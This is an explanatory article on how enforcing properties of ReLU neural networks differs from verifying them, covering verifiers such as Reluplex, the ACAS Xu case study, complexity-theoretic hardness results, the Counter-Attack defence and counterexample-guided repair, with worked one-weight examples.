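# Enforcing Properties of Neural Networks, and How It Differs from Verifying Them

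## What is the difference between verifying a property and enforcing it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable coefficients. A training program tunes these coefficients on examples until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or advising an unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Training produces good average behaviour on inputs that resemble the examples, but it gives no assurance about any particular input outside them. In some uses, engineers need that assurance. For example, the designers of a collision-avoidance system may want to know that the network never advises "carry on" when another aircraft is close, dead ahead and approaching, at any of the infinitely many distances, angles and speeds that fit this description.

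Neural network verification either proves that a trained network satisfies a property on every input the property covers or finds an input on which it does not. Enforcement searches for a network that satisfies the property on all of those inputs and still does its task well. Verification does not change the network, so it offers no remedy when the property fails. Francobaldi (2026) therefore calls it a passive practice in *SMILE*, a doctoral thesis on enforcement.

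### Networks, losses and properties

Most work on either problem concerns ReLU networks, named after the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The units are arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the weighted outputs of the previous layer and a constant (the bias), then applies the ReLU to the sum. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Layer i computes xᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), and "the weights" often means all the entries of the matrices W and the vectors b together. A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive if it is negative. As long as no unit changes state, the network is a linear function of its input, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

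Training chooses a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the output f(x) is from the right answer y for an example x. The training loss is the average loss over the dataset. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step, the program computes the loss on a handful of examples, finds which direction of change in each weight would raise it, and moves every weight a little the other way. The training loss doesn't measure whether the network obeys a rule on unseen inputs, and the data can even conflict with the rule. Francobaldi gives the example of a model that selects job applicants for interview. If the past decisions in the data favoured men, a network that fits them closely will favour men too, and enforcing a fairness rule will slightly reduce its accuracy on those data.

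A property, in the sense that verifiers use, has the form

for all x: Q(x) ⇒ R(f(x)),

where Q is a condition on the input and R a condition on the output. A common property for image classifiers is local robustness: every image x within a distance δ of some given image x₀ gets the same label as x₀. Francobaldi allows several inputs in one rule, so that a property can compare two runs of the network, as in "of two otherwise identical machines, the older never gets the longer predicted life". The form has its limits. He places outside it the laws of physics that take the shape of differential equations, notions of fairness that concern statistics over a whole population, and demands for privacy or explanation.

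### One question inside another

To verify a property is to answer a question about one fixed function f:

is there an x such that Q(x) and not R(f(x))?

Cohen and Stricman (2022) explain in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* that a formula holds for all x exactly when no x satisfies its negation, and a program can search for such an x directly. If it finds one, that x is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. Proving that no such x exists requires an argument that covers every input satisfying Q.

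To enforce a property is to solve an optimisation problem in which f is the unknown:

minimise the training loss of f, subject to: for all x, Q(x) ⇒ R(f(x)).

The loss has to be there, because a network that gives the same output for every input satisfies a great many properties and is useless. Without it a yes-or-no question remains:

is there an f such that, for all x, Q(x) ⇒ R(f(x))?

Enforcing a property adds a second search, for a candidate that satisfies it, and verification is still needed to establish that the proposed candidate has no counterexample. As Francobaldi writes, "in order to enforce, one needs to attack". The additional "there is" also makes the problem harder in the worst case, under standard assumptions of complexity theory.

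Many enforcement methods change an already trained network until it satisfies the property. This is called repair. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, formulate it as minimising a performance measure over the weights, subject to the property holding for every input in the given set. The performance measure may be the training loss or the distance between the new and old weights.

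### A network with one adjustable weight

A very small network is enough to show both problems. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5), with w = 2,

and require that f(x) ≥ 0.1 for every x in [0.2, 1]. Up to x = 0.5 the second unit is inactive and f(x) = x. Beyond 0.5 it is active and f(x) = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The graph therefore climbs to 0.5 and then falls back to f(1) = 0. So x = 1 is a counterexample, as is every other x above 0.9.

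To enforce the property, we treat w as the unknown. On the right-hand piece, f(x) = x − w(x − 0.5), which is linear in x, so its minimum is at one of the two ends. The value is 0.5 at x = 0.5, whatever w is, and 1 − 0.5w at x = 1. The property therefore holds exactly when 1 − 0.5w ≥ 0.1, or w ≤ 1.8. If the performance measure is the distance from the original weight, the best solution is w = 1.8, the allowed value that changes the weight least.

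| x | f(x) with w = 2 | f(x) with w = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Setting w = 0 would also satisfy the property, since f(x) would equal x, but it would remove the downward slope that training presumably produced for a reason. The calculation was easy only because a formula gives the lowest point of f for every w. Nobody has such a formula for a network with thousands of weights, so methods have to search for inputs that violate the property, one setting of the weights at a time.

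It also helps to measure by how much a property holds or fails. Boetius and colleagues do this with a satisfaction function, which is at least 0 exactly when the output is allowed. In the example, f(x) − 0.1 is such a function. Verification then means minimising this function over the permitted inputs, and the property holds if and only if the minimum is not negative. With w = 2 the minimum is −0.1, at x = 1, so x = 1 is the most-violating counterexample. A verifier that completes the minimisation returns this point. An early-exit verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds and might return x = 0.95, where the output falls short by only 0.05.

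### How a complete verifier works

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. A verifier for ReLU networks can be both, because each ReLU has only two cases, and both are linear.

In the example with w = 2, the input of the first unit runs from 0.2 to 1, so this unit is always active. The input of the second unit runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so it can be active or inactive. If it is inactive, x is at most 0.5 and f(x) = x, so the lowest value is 0.2, which satisfies the property. If it is active, f(x) = 1 − x and the lowest value is 0, which violates it. Checking the property therefore takes two small linear problems. With n such units there may be 2ⁿ problems, and for n = 300 this number has 91 digits. In practice, a complete verifier needs a way to avoid solving nearly all of them.

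*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the historical example, extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear equations and inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a formula combining logic with arithmetic has a solution. The encoding gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Equations connect these variables to the neighbouring layers, while lower and upper bounds express the input region and the violation under search. Reluplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break the bounds or give a ReLU an output that doesn't match its input. It then corrects these faults one at a time.

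Katz and colleagues work through a network with two hidden units that returns any input between 0 and 1 unchanged, and ask whether some input in that range gives an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. The network's output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, and raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 to keep the last equation true. A ReLU can't output 0.5 from an input of 0, so the solver changes the ReLU's input to 0.5. This breaks an equation in the first layer, which the solver fixes by setting the network's input to 0.5. After one more correction, the second ReLU has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, and all the constraints hold. The answer is yes, because an input of 0.5 works, and the solver found it without considering the two cases of any ReLU separately.

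Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only as a last resort, which in the experiments meant after correcting that ReLU five times. Meanwhile it kept tightening the bounds on the variables, and a unit needed no split once the bounds ruled out either negative or positive inputs. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others. They compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two aircraft-control networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The optimisation package Gurobi answered three. Of four general SMT solvers, two answered two queries each and two answered none. All eight queries had a solution, so the comparison tests how well the programs find a solution, not how well they prove that none exists.

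Later verifiers mostly rely on branch and bound, which combines the same case distinctions with a fast approximate check. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this on a network with two inputs and a single output O, for which O + 2.5 must never be negative. The approximate check computes a score, and a positive score proves the property. For the full problem the score is −2.1, and the check returns a possible counterexample, but running the network on it shows that it is a false alarm. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the sign of one ReLU's input. Within each half that ReLU is linear, so the check has less to approximate. Both halves again give false alarms, so the verifier splits each of them once more. Two of the four parts now have a score of 0.4, which proves the property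 there, and a third gives another false alarm with a score of −0.3. The last part has a score of −1.4 and yields an input that does break the property, so the verifier stops. If there had been no such input, it would have kept splitting until it had proved every part.

Off-the-shelf software for mixed-integer programming can make the same case distinctions. *Verification* (Wong, 2022), a set of lecture notes, describes an encoding that gives each undecided ReLU an extra variable that can only be 0 or 1. If the variable is 1, the constraints force the unit's output to equal its input, and if it is 0, they force the output to 0.

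### Incomplete verifiers and falsifiers

An incomplete verifier saves time by leaving out the case distinctions. It encloses the network's possible outputs in a larger set with a simpler shape. If the larger set contains no forbidden output, the network cannot produce one, so the proof is sound. If it does contain one, the network may or may not be able to produce it, so the result is "unknown". Cohen and Stricman classify ReluVal, which computes lower and upper bounds for each unit, layer by layer, as an incomplete verifier.

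The small network with w = 1.8, for which the property holds, shows how much the enclosure matters. A crude estimate treats the two units as independent. The first outputs at least 0.2 and the second at most 0.5, so f(x) is at least 0.2 − 1.8 × 0.5 = −0.7, and the verdict is "unknown". The triangle relaxation in Wong's notes is tighter. It draws a straight line above the kink of the second unit, from 0 at x = 0.2 to 0.5 at x = 1, so this unit's output never exceeds 0.625(x − 0.2). Therefore f(x) is at least 0.225 − 0.125x, which never drops below 0.1 on the interval. This proves the property without splitting into cases. For larger networks even the triangle may be too coarse, and the verifier must then either return "unknown" or use branch and bound.

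Falsifiers test concrete inputs in search of a counterexample rather than attempting a proof. Adversarial attacks on image classifiers do this when they look for a tiny change to a picture that alters its label. One widely used attack, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere in the permitted region and moves step by step in whichever direction brings the output closer to a violation. In the example with w = 2, a search starting at x = 0.7 follows decreasing values of f to x = 1, where it finds the counterexample. A search starting at x = 0.4 moves the other way, to x = 0.2, where f is 0.2 and every permitted step increases it. The search stops there without finding a counterexample, although the property is false.

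The literature uses the words "sound" and "complete" inconsistently. Boetius and colleagues apply them to the search for counterexamples. A searcher is sound if it reports no false counterexamples, and complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Projected gradient descent is then sound but incomplete. Francobaldi applies the words to the claim that a property holds, and lists the same attack as complete but unsound. If a failed attack counts as the verdict "valid", the attack will pass every valid property, along with some invalid ones. The two usages are equivalent for a tool such as Reluplex, which either proves the property or returns a counterexample. For weaker tools, soundness in one usage corresponds to completeness in the other.

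Soundness depends on the program as well as the algorithm. Katz and colleagues prove their procedure sound and complete, but their implementation uses rounded numbers for speed. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and resets its equations if the error grows too large. They say this raises confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, which have since become a widely used test case. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its logic in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it appears,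 its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, though Wong's notes mistakenly give 300 per layer.

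One of the ten properties concerns an intruder approaching almost head-on. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about three and a half degrees of straight ahead, and flying nearly straight at the other aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. In all such situations, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any finite number of tests leaves gaps between the tested points. Reluplex proved that the property holds for all 42 networks it applies to, in just under eight hours total.

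Reluplex did not prove every property. On one, about strong turns at large vertical separation, it ran out of time. Another, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow, was false for 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore mean either that the network is faulty or that the property is too strict. A third property failed because of a real fault in one network. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network was supposed to repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict", but after about eleven hours Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had also shown the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues announced that the network would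 be retrained to fix it.

### Three strengths of enforcement

Ordinary retraining may remove that counterexample but leave others or create new ones. Whether the result counts as enforcement depends on how much assurance the method gives about the new network. Francobaldi distinguishes three levels of assurance: heuristic, certified and guaranteed.

Heuristic enforcement makes violations rarer, and the evidence that it worked is a percentage on test data. In adversarial training, the usual example, a falsifier searches near the training examples for inputs that the network gets wrong, and the training step then lowers the loss on those inputs. The method therefore depends on how well the falsifier searches. In the one-weight network, a falsifier that always started below x = 0.5 would find no violation, so nothing in training would move w away from 2. Strictly speaking, such methods do not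 enforce the property, because violations can remain.

With certified enforcement, the network comes with a check that runs on every new input while the network is in use, and either certifies that the property holds there or warns that it may not. Francobaldi's examples include CROWN-IBP, which trains a classifier to keep its labels under small changes to the training images and can run its robustness check again on any later image. Allowing warnings is reasonable in classification because no classifier can be robust around every possible input unless it always gives the same answer. An input right beside the border between two classes has neighbours on the other side, so a warning is correct there.

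If enforcement is guaranteed, even a complete verifier could find no counterexample for the resulting network. HardNet, for instance, adds a final layer that moves any forbidden output into the allowed set. In the running example, such a layer would raise every output below 0.1 to 0.1 for x in [0.2, 1]. The property would then hold with w still at 2, and the output would stay at 0.1 from x = 0.9 to x = 1 instead of falling to 0.

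## Is enforcing a property harder than verifying it?

One formal version of enforcement is harder than verification in the worst case, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true. Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with their size, and the two problems fall into different classes. The result depends on which networks enforcement may choose from.

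### NP, coNP and Σ₂ᴾ

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of length n never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the questions that such algorithms can answer. The wider class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time program can check, even if finding the evidence takes far longer. "Does this network have a counterexample?" is in NP, because the counterexample is the evidence and checking it takes one run of the network.

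A problem is in coNP when its "no" answers have short proofs. Whether the property holds for every input is such a problem, because one counterexample proves that it doesn't. When the property does hold, there may be no short proof, and a complete verifier may have to check exponentially many cases.

Σ₂ᴾ (read "sigma two P") contains questions of the form "is there a y such that, for all z, a quick check succeeds?" For enforcement, y is a choice of weights and z is an input. Someone can write down the weights they propose, but checking that the network then satisfies the property on every input is itself a verification problem.

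Verifying a property by naive search on a network with 20 binary inputs takes about a million runs, one for each of the 2²⁰ possible inputs. Enforcing the property by choosing 10 binary weights means testing up to 1,024 networks this way, or about a billion runs. The larger number alone does not put enforcement in a harder complexity class, because searching for a counterexample over 30 binary inputs takes just as many runs. The important difference is how much checking remains after a correct guess. One run confirms a guessed counterexample, but 10 guessed weights must still be tested on about a million inputs.

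Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are polynomial-time translations of one problem into another. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class.

### Two reductions from logic

Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that, given a ReLU classifier, an input and a distance ε, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within ε gets a different label. Proving local robustness, meaning that no such input exists, is therefore coNP-complete. Katz and colleagues had already shown this kind of hardness for linear properties in general, and Marro and Lombardi extended it to the special case of attacks on a classifier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that even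 for a single ReLU layer, it is coNP-complete to decide whether different inputs always give different outputs.

The reduction for attacks starts from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. An instance is a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Marro and Lombardi build a classifier with one input per variable. The attack starts from the point where every input is ½ and may change each input by up to ½, so each input can take any value from 0 to 1. The network treats values above ½ as true and all others as false, using the difference of two ReLUs to make a step from 0 to 1. The step has a slope, but if the inputs have finite precision, the slope can be made narrower than the gap between neighbouring values, so that no input lands on it. More steps and sums compute "and",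 "or" and "not". The classifier gives the starting point label 0. It gives any other input label 1 exactly when the corresponding truth values satisfy the formula, so an attack can change the label if and only if the formula has a solution.

For enforcement, Marro and Lombardi start from a formula R(u, v) with two groups of variables and ask whether some choice of u makes R false for every choice of v, which is a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem. They build the same kind of classifier, but the u variables are parameters, each 0 or 1, and only the v variables are inputs. The starting point has label 0 whatever the parameters are, so the classifier is robust there exactly when R(u, v) is false for every v. Finding parameters that make a ReLU classifier robust around even a single input is therefore Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

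With one variable in each group, we can check the construction by hand. Let R be "u and v have different values". For either value of u, the input v with the opposite value makes R true and changes the label, so no parameter value makes this classifier robust. If R is instead "u and v are both 1", setting u = 0 makes R false for every v, so the classifier is robust.

### Constant networks and the choice of parameters

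If training could set every weight freely, setting the last layer's weights to zero would make the output constant, and a constant classifier is robust around every input. Marro and Lombardi do not require accuracy, so without some restriction on the parameters, the answer to their question would always be yes. They restrict the parameters with a validity function v (unrelated to the variables v above), a polynomial-time test that accepts some parameter sets and rejects others. In the reduction, v accepts only zeros and ones, and the rest of the network is fixed. A robust network in this construction is still constant on the whole region the attack can reach, but it is hard to determine whether any permitted setting produces such a network.

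The definition printed in the theorem does not quite express this. It asks for parameters θ such that

v(θ) = 1 ⇒ the classifier with parameters θ is robust.

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so any invalid θ would satisfy this one. In the reduction, setting a parameter to 2 would make every answer yes. Marro and Lombardi's proofs in the appendix require θ to be valid and the classifier to be robust, so they mean "and" rather than an implication. The theorem makes sense with that change.

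The difficulty of enforcement depends on which parameters the validity function accepts. If it accepts only one parameter set, enforcement amounts to verifying that network. If it accepts everything, the constant network solves the problem. The Σ₂ᴾ-complete cases lie between these extremes. In practice, training usually restricts the parameters by requiring accuracy. A validity function can express this requirement, for example by accepting only weights that classify 95% of a given dataset correctly, so this kind of training is in Σ₂ᴾ when the weights have finite precision. The reduction doesn't prove that such training is among the hardest problems in that class, because the constraints it uses apply to individual parameters rather than to accuracy.

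Accuracy also conflicts with robustness if the property covers too many inputs. As Francobaldi points out, only a constant classifier can be robust around every input. Useful robustness properties therefore apply to selected inputs, such as the training images, and Marro and Lombardi's result shows that one selected input is enough to make the problem hard.

### How strict is the gap?

Francobaldi cites this theorem for the claim that enforcing is "strictly harder than verifying, unless P=NP". That condition is too weak. If P = NP, both problems are easy, but P ≠ NP alone does not imply that enforcing is harder. Suppose that NP = coNP, so that every property that holds has a short proof. The weights and that proof could then serve as evidence of a successful enforcement, which would put enforcement in NP. Nobody has ruled out that NP = coNP while P ≠ NP. If NP and coNP differ, Σ₂ᴾ is larger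 than both, because it contains both. Enforcing is therefore strictly harder exactly when NP ≠ coNP, an assumption that implies P ≠ NP and may be stronger. Francobaldi's preceding sentence does name a sufficient assumption, the polynomial hierarchy conjecture, which is that adding further alternations of "there is" and "for all" keeps producing harder problems. Marro and Lombardi rely on it too.

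Enforcement problems may be hard even for a fast program that can call a perfect verifier. For example, a backdoored image classifier gives a chosen label to every image that carries a certain small patch, so detecting a backdoor means deciding whether a single patch works on all images. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the patch uses values from a finite list. A polynomial-time program with a perfect verifier therefore can't always solve it unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to Δ₂ᴾ, which is conjectured not to happen.

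The argument depends only on completeness, so it also applies to Marro and Lombardi's problem. On some instances, a loop that alternates between running a verifier and correcting the weights will either need more than polynomially many rounds or fail to reach an answer, even if every correction solves an NP problem exactly.

### Real-valued weights

Cohen and Stricman stated in 2022, without proof, that putting "there exist weights" in front of the robustness formula makes the problem complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. However, their repair method searches over real numbers, and Marro and Lombardi's theorem requires parameters with short encodings.

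Real-valued inputs cause no such trouble while the weights are fixed, because linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or" then describe every ReLU network. Wurm applies Eduardo Sontag's 1985 theorem, which places such formulas in the polynomial hierarchy according to how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. Verification is therefore in coNP even without assuming finite precision. Comparing two runs of the network does not raise the complexity class either, since a single "for all" can cover both inputs. For example, checking monotonicity is coNP-complete.

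Unknown weights are different because the network multiplies them by its inputs. In the one-weight network, f(x) = x − w(x − 0.5) for x > 0.5, so when w and x are both unknown, the formula contains their product, wx. With more layers, unknown weights also multiply one another, and the constraints become polynomial. The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

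Such solutions may be impossible to write down briefly. If x₁ = 2 and each further variable is the square of the previous one, then x₃₁ has more than a billion binary digits, although the system that defines it fits on a page. *Why ReLU?* (2026) gives this lack of short evidence as one reason theorists believe ∃ℝ is strictly larger than NP.

Wurm shows that the products alone can cause this jump. He considers networks without ReLUs, in which each unit just passes on its weighted sum. With fixed weights, the verification problems he classified earlier are all in P for these networks. But if each weight may lie anywhere in its own small interval, deciding whether some weights and some input together produce an unsafe output is ∃ℝ-complete, even if the intervals shrink as the network grows. The proof uses networks in which two connections share a weight. Wurm leaves open whether the result holds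 when every connection has its own weight and interval.

Wurm defines repair as deciding whether changing at most k weights can make a property hold for every input in a region. If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ. If they are real numbers, it is in ∃∀ℝ, the second level of the hierarchy above ∃ℝ. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists robustness among three typical reasons for a problem to be at this level. Both of Wurm's results for repair are upper bounds on its difficulty. He conjectures that the problems are complete for their classes but doesn't prove it.

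The continuous and discrete versions of the repair problem can also have different answers. Repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the result, which Wurm describes as a change of problem. In the one-weight example, the best continuous repair of w = 2 is w = 1.8. If the hardware stores weights in steps of 0.5, 1.8 rounds back to 2, which violates the property again. A search over only the values the hardware can store would have chosen w = 1.5.

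### What worst cases predict

Training a network is hard in the worst case even when there is no property to enforce. Deciding whether some choice of weights brings the total error below a threshold is ∃ℝ-complete, according to the catalogue of results in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024). This holds even for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs, the case treated in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022). Yet engineers train enormous networks well enough to use. *Oracle Separations for RPH* (2025) attributes this to careful architectures with built-in redundancy, diverse data and many tricks that a large community developed over decades. Enforcing properties could likewise turn out to be workable in practice, even if it is hard in the worst case.

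Marro and Lombardi still expect the asymmetry to matter in practice. They argue by analogy with logic, where formulas that combine "there is" with "for all" are in practice much harder to solve than plain satisfiability problems. They also point to the many defences against adversarial attacks that later attacks broke, including defensive distillation, several detectors of manipulated inputs and combinations of weak defences.

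That record is consistent with their theorem but weak evidence for it, because they name other advantages that attackers have. An attacker can query the finished model and needs to succeed on only one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. Any of these advantages could explain why defences were broken, even if the two problems were equally hard.

### Checking each input when the network is used

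The hardness result concerns robustness that training must build into the weights. Marro and Lombardi's method, Counter-Attack, avoids the search for such weights by leaving the network unchanged and checking each input as it arrives. It runs an exact attack, which always finds the nearest input with a different label. If that input is more than ε away, Counter-Attack returns the network's label. Otherwise it flags the original input, which the system can reject or pass to a slower model or a person. In Francobaldi's terms, this is certified enforcement.

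The guarantee follows from the symmetry of distance. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, at most ε away, and the label changes. Then x is also within ε of x′ and has a different label, so the check flags x′. No change of size ε or less can therefore turn one accepted label into another. (The theorem in the paper refers to attacks of radius "greater than or equal to" ε, but its proof covers changes up to ε.) The guarantee does not extend to accuracy, since the network may have mislabelled x before the attack.

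Suppose a classifier takes one input between 0 and 1 and switches from label A to label B at 0.5, and ε is 0.1. An attacker who moves an input from 0.45 to 0.52 changes its label, but Counter-Attack flags 0.52 because 0.45 has a different label and is less than ε away. To get an input accepted as B, the attacker has to move it beyond 0.6.

Finding such a point can be hard when the classifier has many inputs. An attacker who may make changes larger than ε needs an input that has the wrong label and whose neighbours within ε all share that label. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether one exists, a "there is, for all" question, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Running the defence requires only an exact attack, which is NP-hard, so the defender has the easier problem. Marro and Lombardi also show that attacking a classifier can be at most one level of the polynomial hierarchy harder than running it,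 so no defence can achieve a larger gap by this measure. As before, the result concerns the worst case. The attack is easy in the one-input example, where the attacker moves to 0.7, and they expect attacks to be easy in practice when the permitted change is much larger than ε.

However, Counter-Attack flags every input near a boundary between labels, even if nobody has tampered with it. If the inputs in the example are spread evenly, it flags a fifth of them. It flags fewer inputs when the network is robust on more of them, so Marro and Lombardi recommend the method as a complement to robust training.

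Exact attacks are also slow. Marro and Lombardi compared them with fast heuristic attacks on small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, that classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs. They used roughly 2,250 test images from each dataset. The main experiments, including test runs, took about 45,000 hours of processor-core time. Even so, the exact solver could not determine the nearest input that the network labelled differently in, on average, 12% of cases for the digits and 16% for the photographs.

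A pool of seven heuristic attacks overestimated the exact distances, where these were known, by only 2% to 5% on average. With settings that required less computation, the attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer. If Counter-Attack uses them instead of the exact attack, every flag is still justified, but the guarantee is lost because heuristic attacks can miss counterexamples. The errors were fairly regular, so a statistical correction can reduce these misses but not rule them out.

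## How does a loop of verifying and correcting work?

Counterexample-guided repair changes a faulty network, whereas Counter-Attack leaves it unchanged and guards its inputs. In each round of repair, a verifier searches for counterexamples, then a correction step adjusts the weights until the network behaves properly on every counterexample found so far.

### The loop

The program keeps a list of counterexamples, empty at first, and repeats three steps:

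1. Run the verifier on the current network. If it proves the property, stop and return this network.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample it returns to the list.
3. Choose new weights that satisfy the property on every input in the list, at the least cost to performance, and go back to step 1.

The list makes the enforcement problem manageable. A property that covers an interval of inputs imposes one constraint for each of them, so there are infinitely many, and no optimisation program can read them all in. Step 3 solves a smaller problem:

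minimise J(θ), subject to: s(f(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, J for the cost (such as the training loss or the distance from the old weights), s for the satisfaction function and x₁, …, x_N for the stored counterexamples. Each round adds one constraint, or one per violated property if there are several.

A network that satisfies the property on all inputs also satisfies it on the stored ones, so the lowest objective value achievable on the stored inputs is no higher than the lowest achievable when the property must hold everywhere. If the verifier then proves the property for the network from step 3, no other network with the property has a lower objective value. Boetius and colleagues prove this and show that it also holds for local optima. If step 3 finds the best weights only within some neighbourhood, the final network is the best nearby network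 that satisfies the property. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee even a local optimum, so the theorem describes an ideal version of the loop.

The intermediate networks are guaranteed to satisfy the property only on the stored inputs. Any guarantee beyond those inputs comes from the last call to the verifier, and it is an open question for most neural networks whether the loop must ever reach that call.

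This loop is modeled on one from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced the original in 2006, and it became known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A programmer supplies a program with holes in it and a specification of what the finished program should do. One solver fills the holes so that the program is right on a few stored inputs. Another searches for an input on which the completed program is wrong, and that input is added to the stored ones. In network repair, the weights take the place of the holes. The synthesis loop must end if the program has finitely many possible inputs, because each round adds a new one. Boetius and colleagues point out that this argument does not apply to networks with real-valued inputs.

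### A run on the one-weight network

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5) starts with w = 2 and should satisfy f(x) ≥ 0.1 for every x in [0.2, 1]. The objective is to minimize the distance of w from 2. Suppose an early-exit verifier first returns the counterexample x = 0.95.

| Round | w | Verifier's answer | f at that input | Constraint added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | x = 0.95 | 0.05 | w ≤ 1.889 |
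| 2 | 1.889 | x = 1 | 0.056 | w ≤ 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | property proved | – | – |

In round 1, the correction has to satisfy 0.95 − 0.45w ≥ 0.1, which gives w ≤ 0.85/0.45 ≈ 1.889. The optimal choice is the largest permitted value. This raises the output at 0.95 to exactly 0.1 and also removes the counterexamples between 0.9 and 0.95, although the verifier did not return them. Those beyond 0.95 remain. In round 2, the verifier returns one of them, x = 1, and the new constraint 1 − 0.5w ≥ 0.1 gives w ≤ 1.8. The third call to the verifier produces a proof. The final value, w = 1.8, is the optimum that the direct calculation gave earlier, as the theorem requires. If the verifier had returned x = 1 first, one correction would have been enough.

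Step 3 was easy here because it involved only one inequality with one unknown. In a real network, the constraint for each stored input contains thousands of unknown weights, and weights from different layers multiply one another. Repair methods differ mostly in how they deal with this.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

The simplest correction is to add the counterexamples to the training set and train again. Pulina and Tacchella (2010) built this into a tool called NeVer, described in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They tried it on a small network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. All 141 training examples came from positions within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the network's predictions were supposed to stay in that range too.

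The units of this network use a smooth S-shaped function instead of the ReLU. NeVer encloses the curve in a row of boxes, which makes the problem one of linear arithmetic. If wide boxes cause a false alarm, NeVer narrows them and tries again. The network's typical error was only 2.4 centimetres, yet NeVer found inputs for which the network predicted positions outside the range. It still found genuine violations with the limit at 0.55 metres. The first limit it could prove was 0.575 metres, which took about six seconds.

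NeVer uses the false alarms to repair the network. Each is an input on which a slightly less precise network would break the rule, so Pulina and Tacchella add it to the training set. They report that the retrained networks were safer than the originals, meaning they had fewer violations, but only running the verifier again can show whether any remain. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella (2020) keep this mechanism for deeper networks in *NeVer 2.0* and describe it as a kind of adversarial training guided by verification.

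Retraining may not even correct the counterexamples added to the training data. Suppose that ten training examples in the one-weight problem have x = 1 and give 0 as the right answer, and that repair adds an eleventh at x = 1 with the answer 0.1. On these eleven examples alone, the squared error is smallest when f(1) = 0.1/11 ≈ 0.009, which means w ≈ 1.98. x = 1 is still a counterexample because the ten old examples outweigh the new one.

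### Letting a verifier compute the weights

In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead solve step 3 exactly. A verifier normally takes fixed weights and searches for an input, but they fix the inputs to the stored counterexamples and have the verifier search for weights.

This works if the weights change in only one layer. For a given input, the numbers that enter this layer are known, so each unknown weight is multiplied by a constant. Everything after the layer is an ordinary ReLU network with fixed weights. The whole computation can be written as a new network whose inputs are the weight changes, and a standard verifier can search it.

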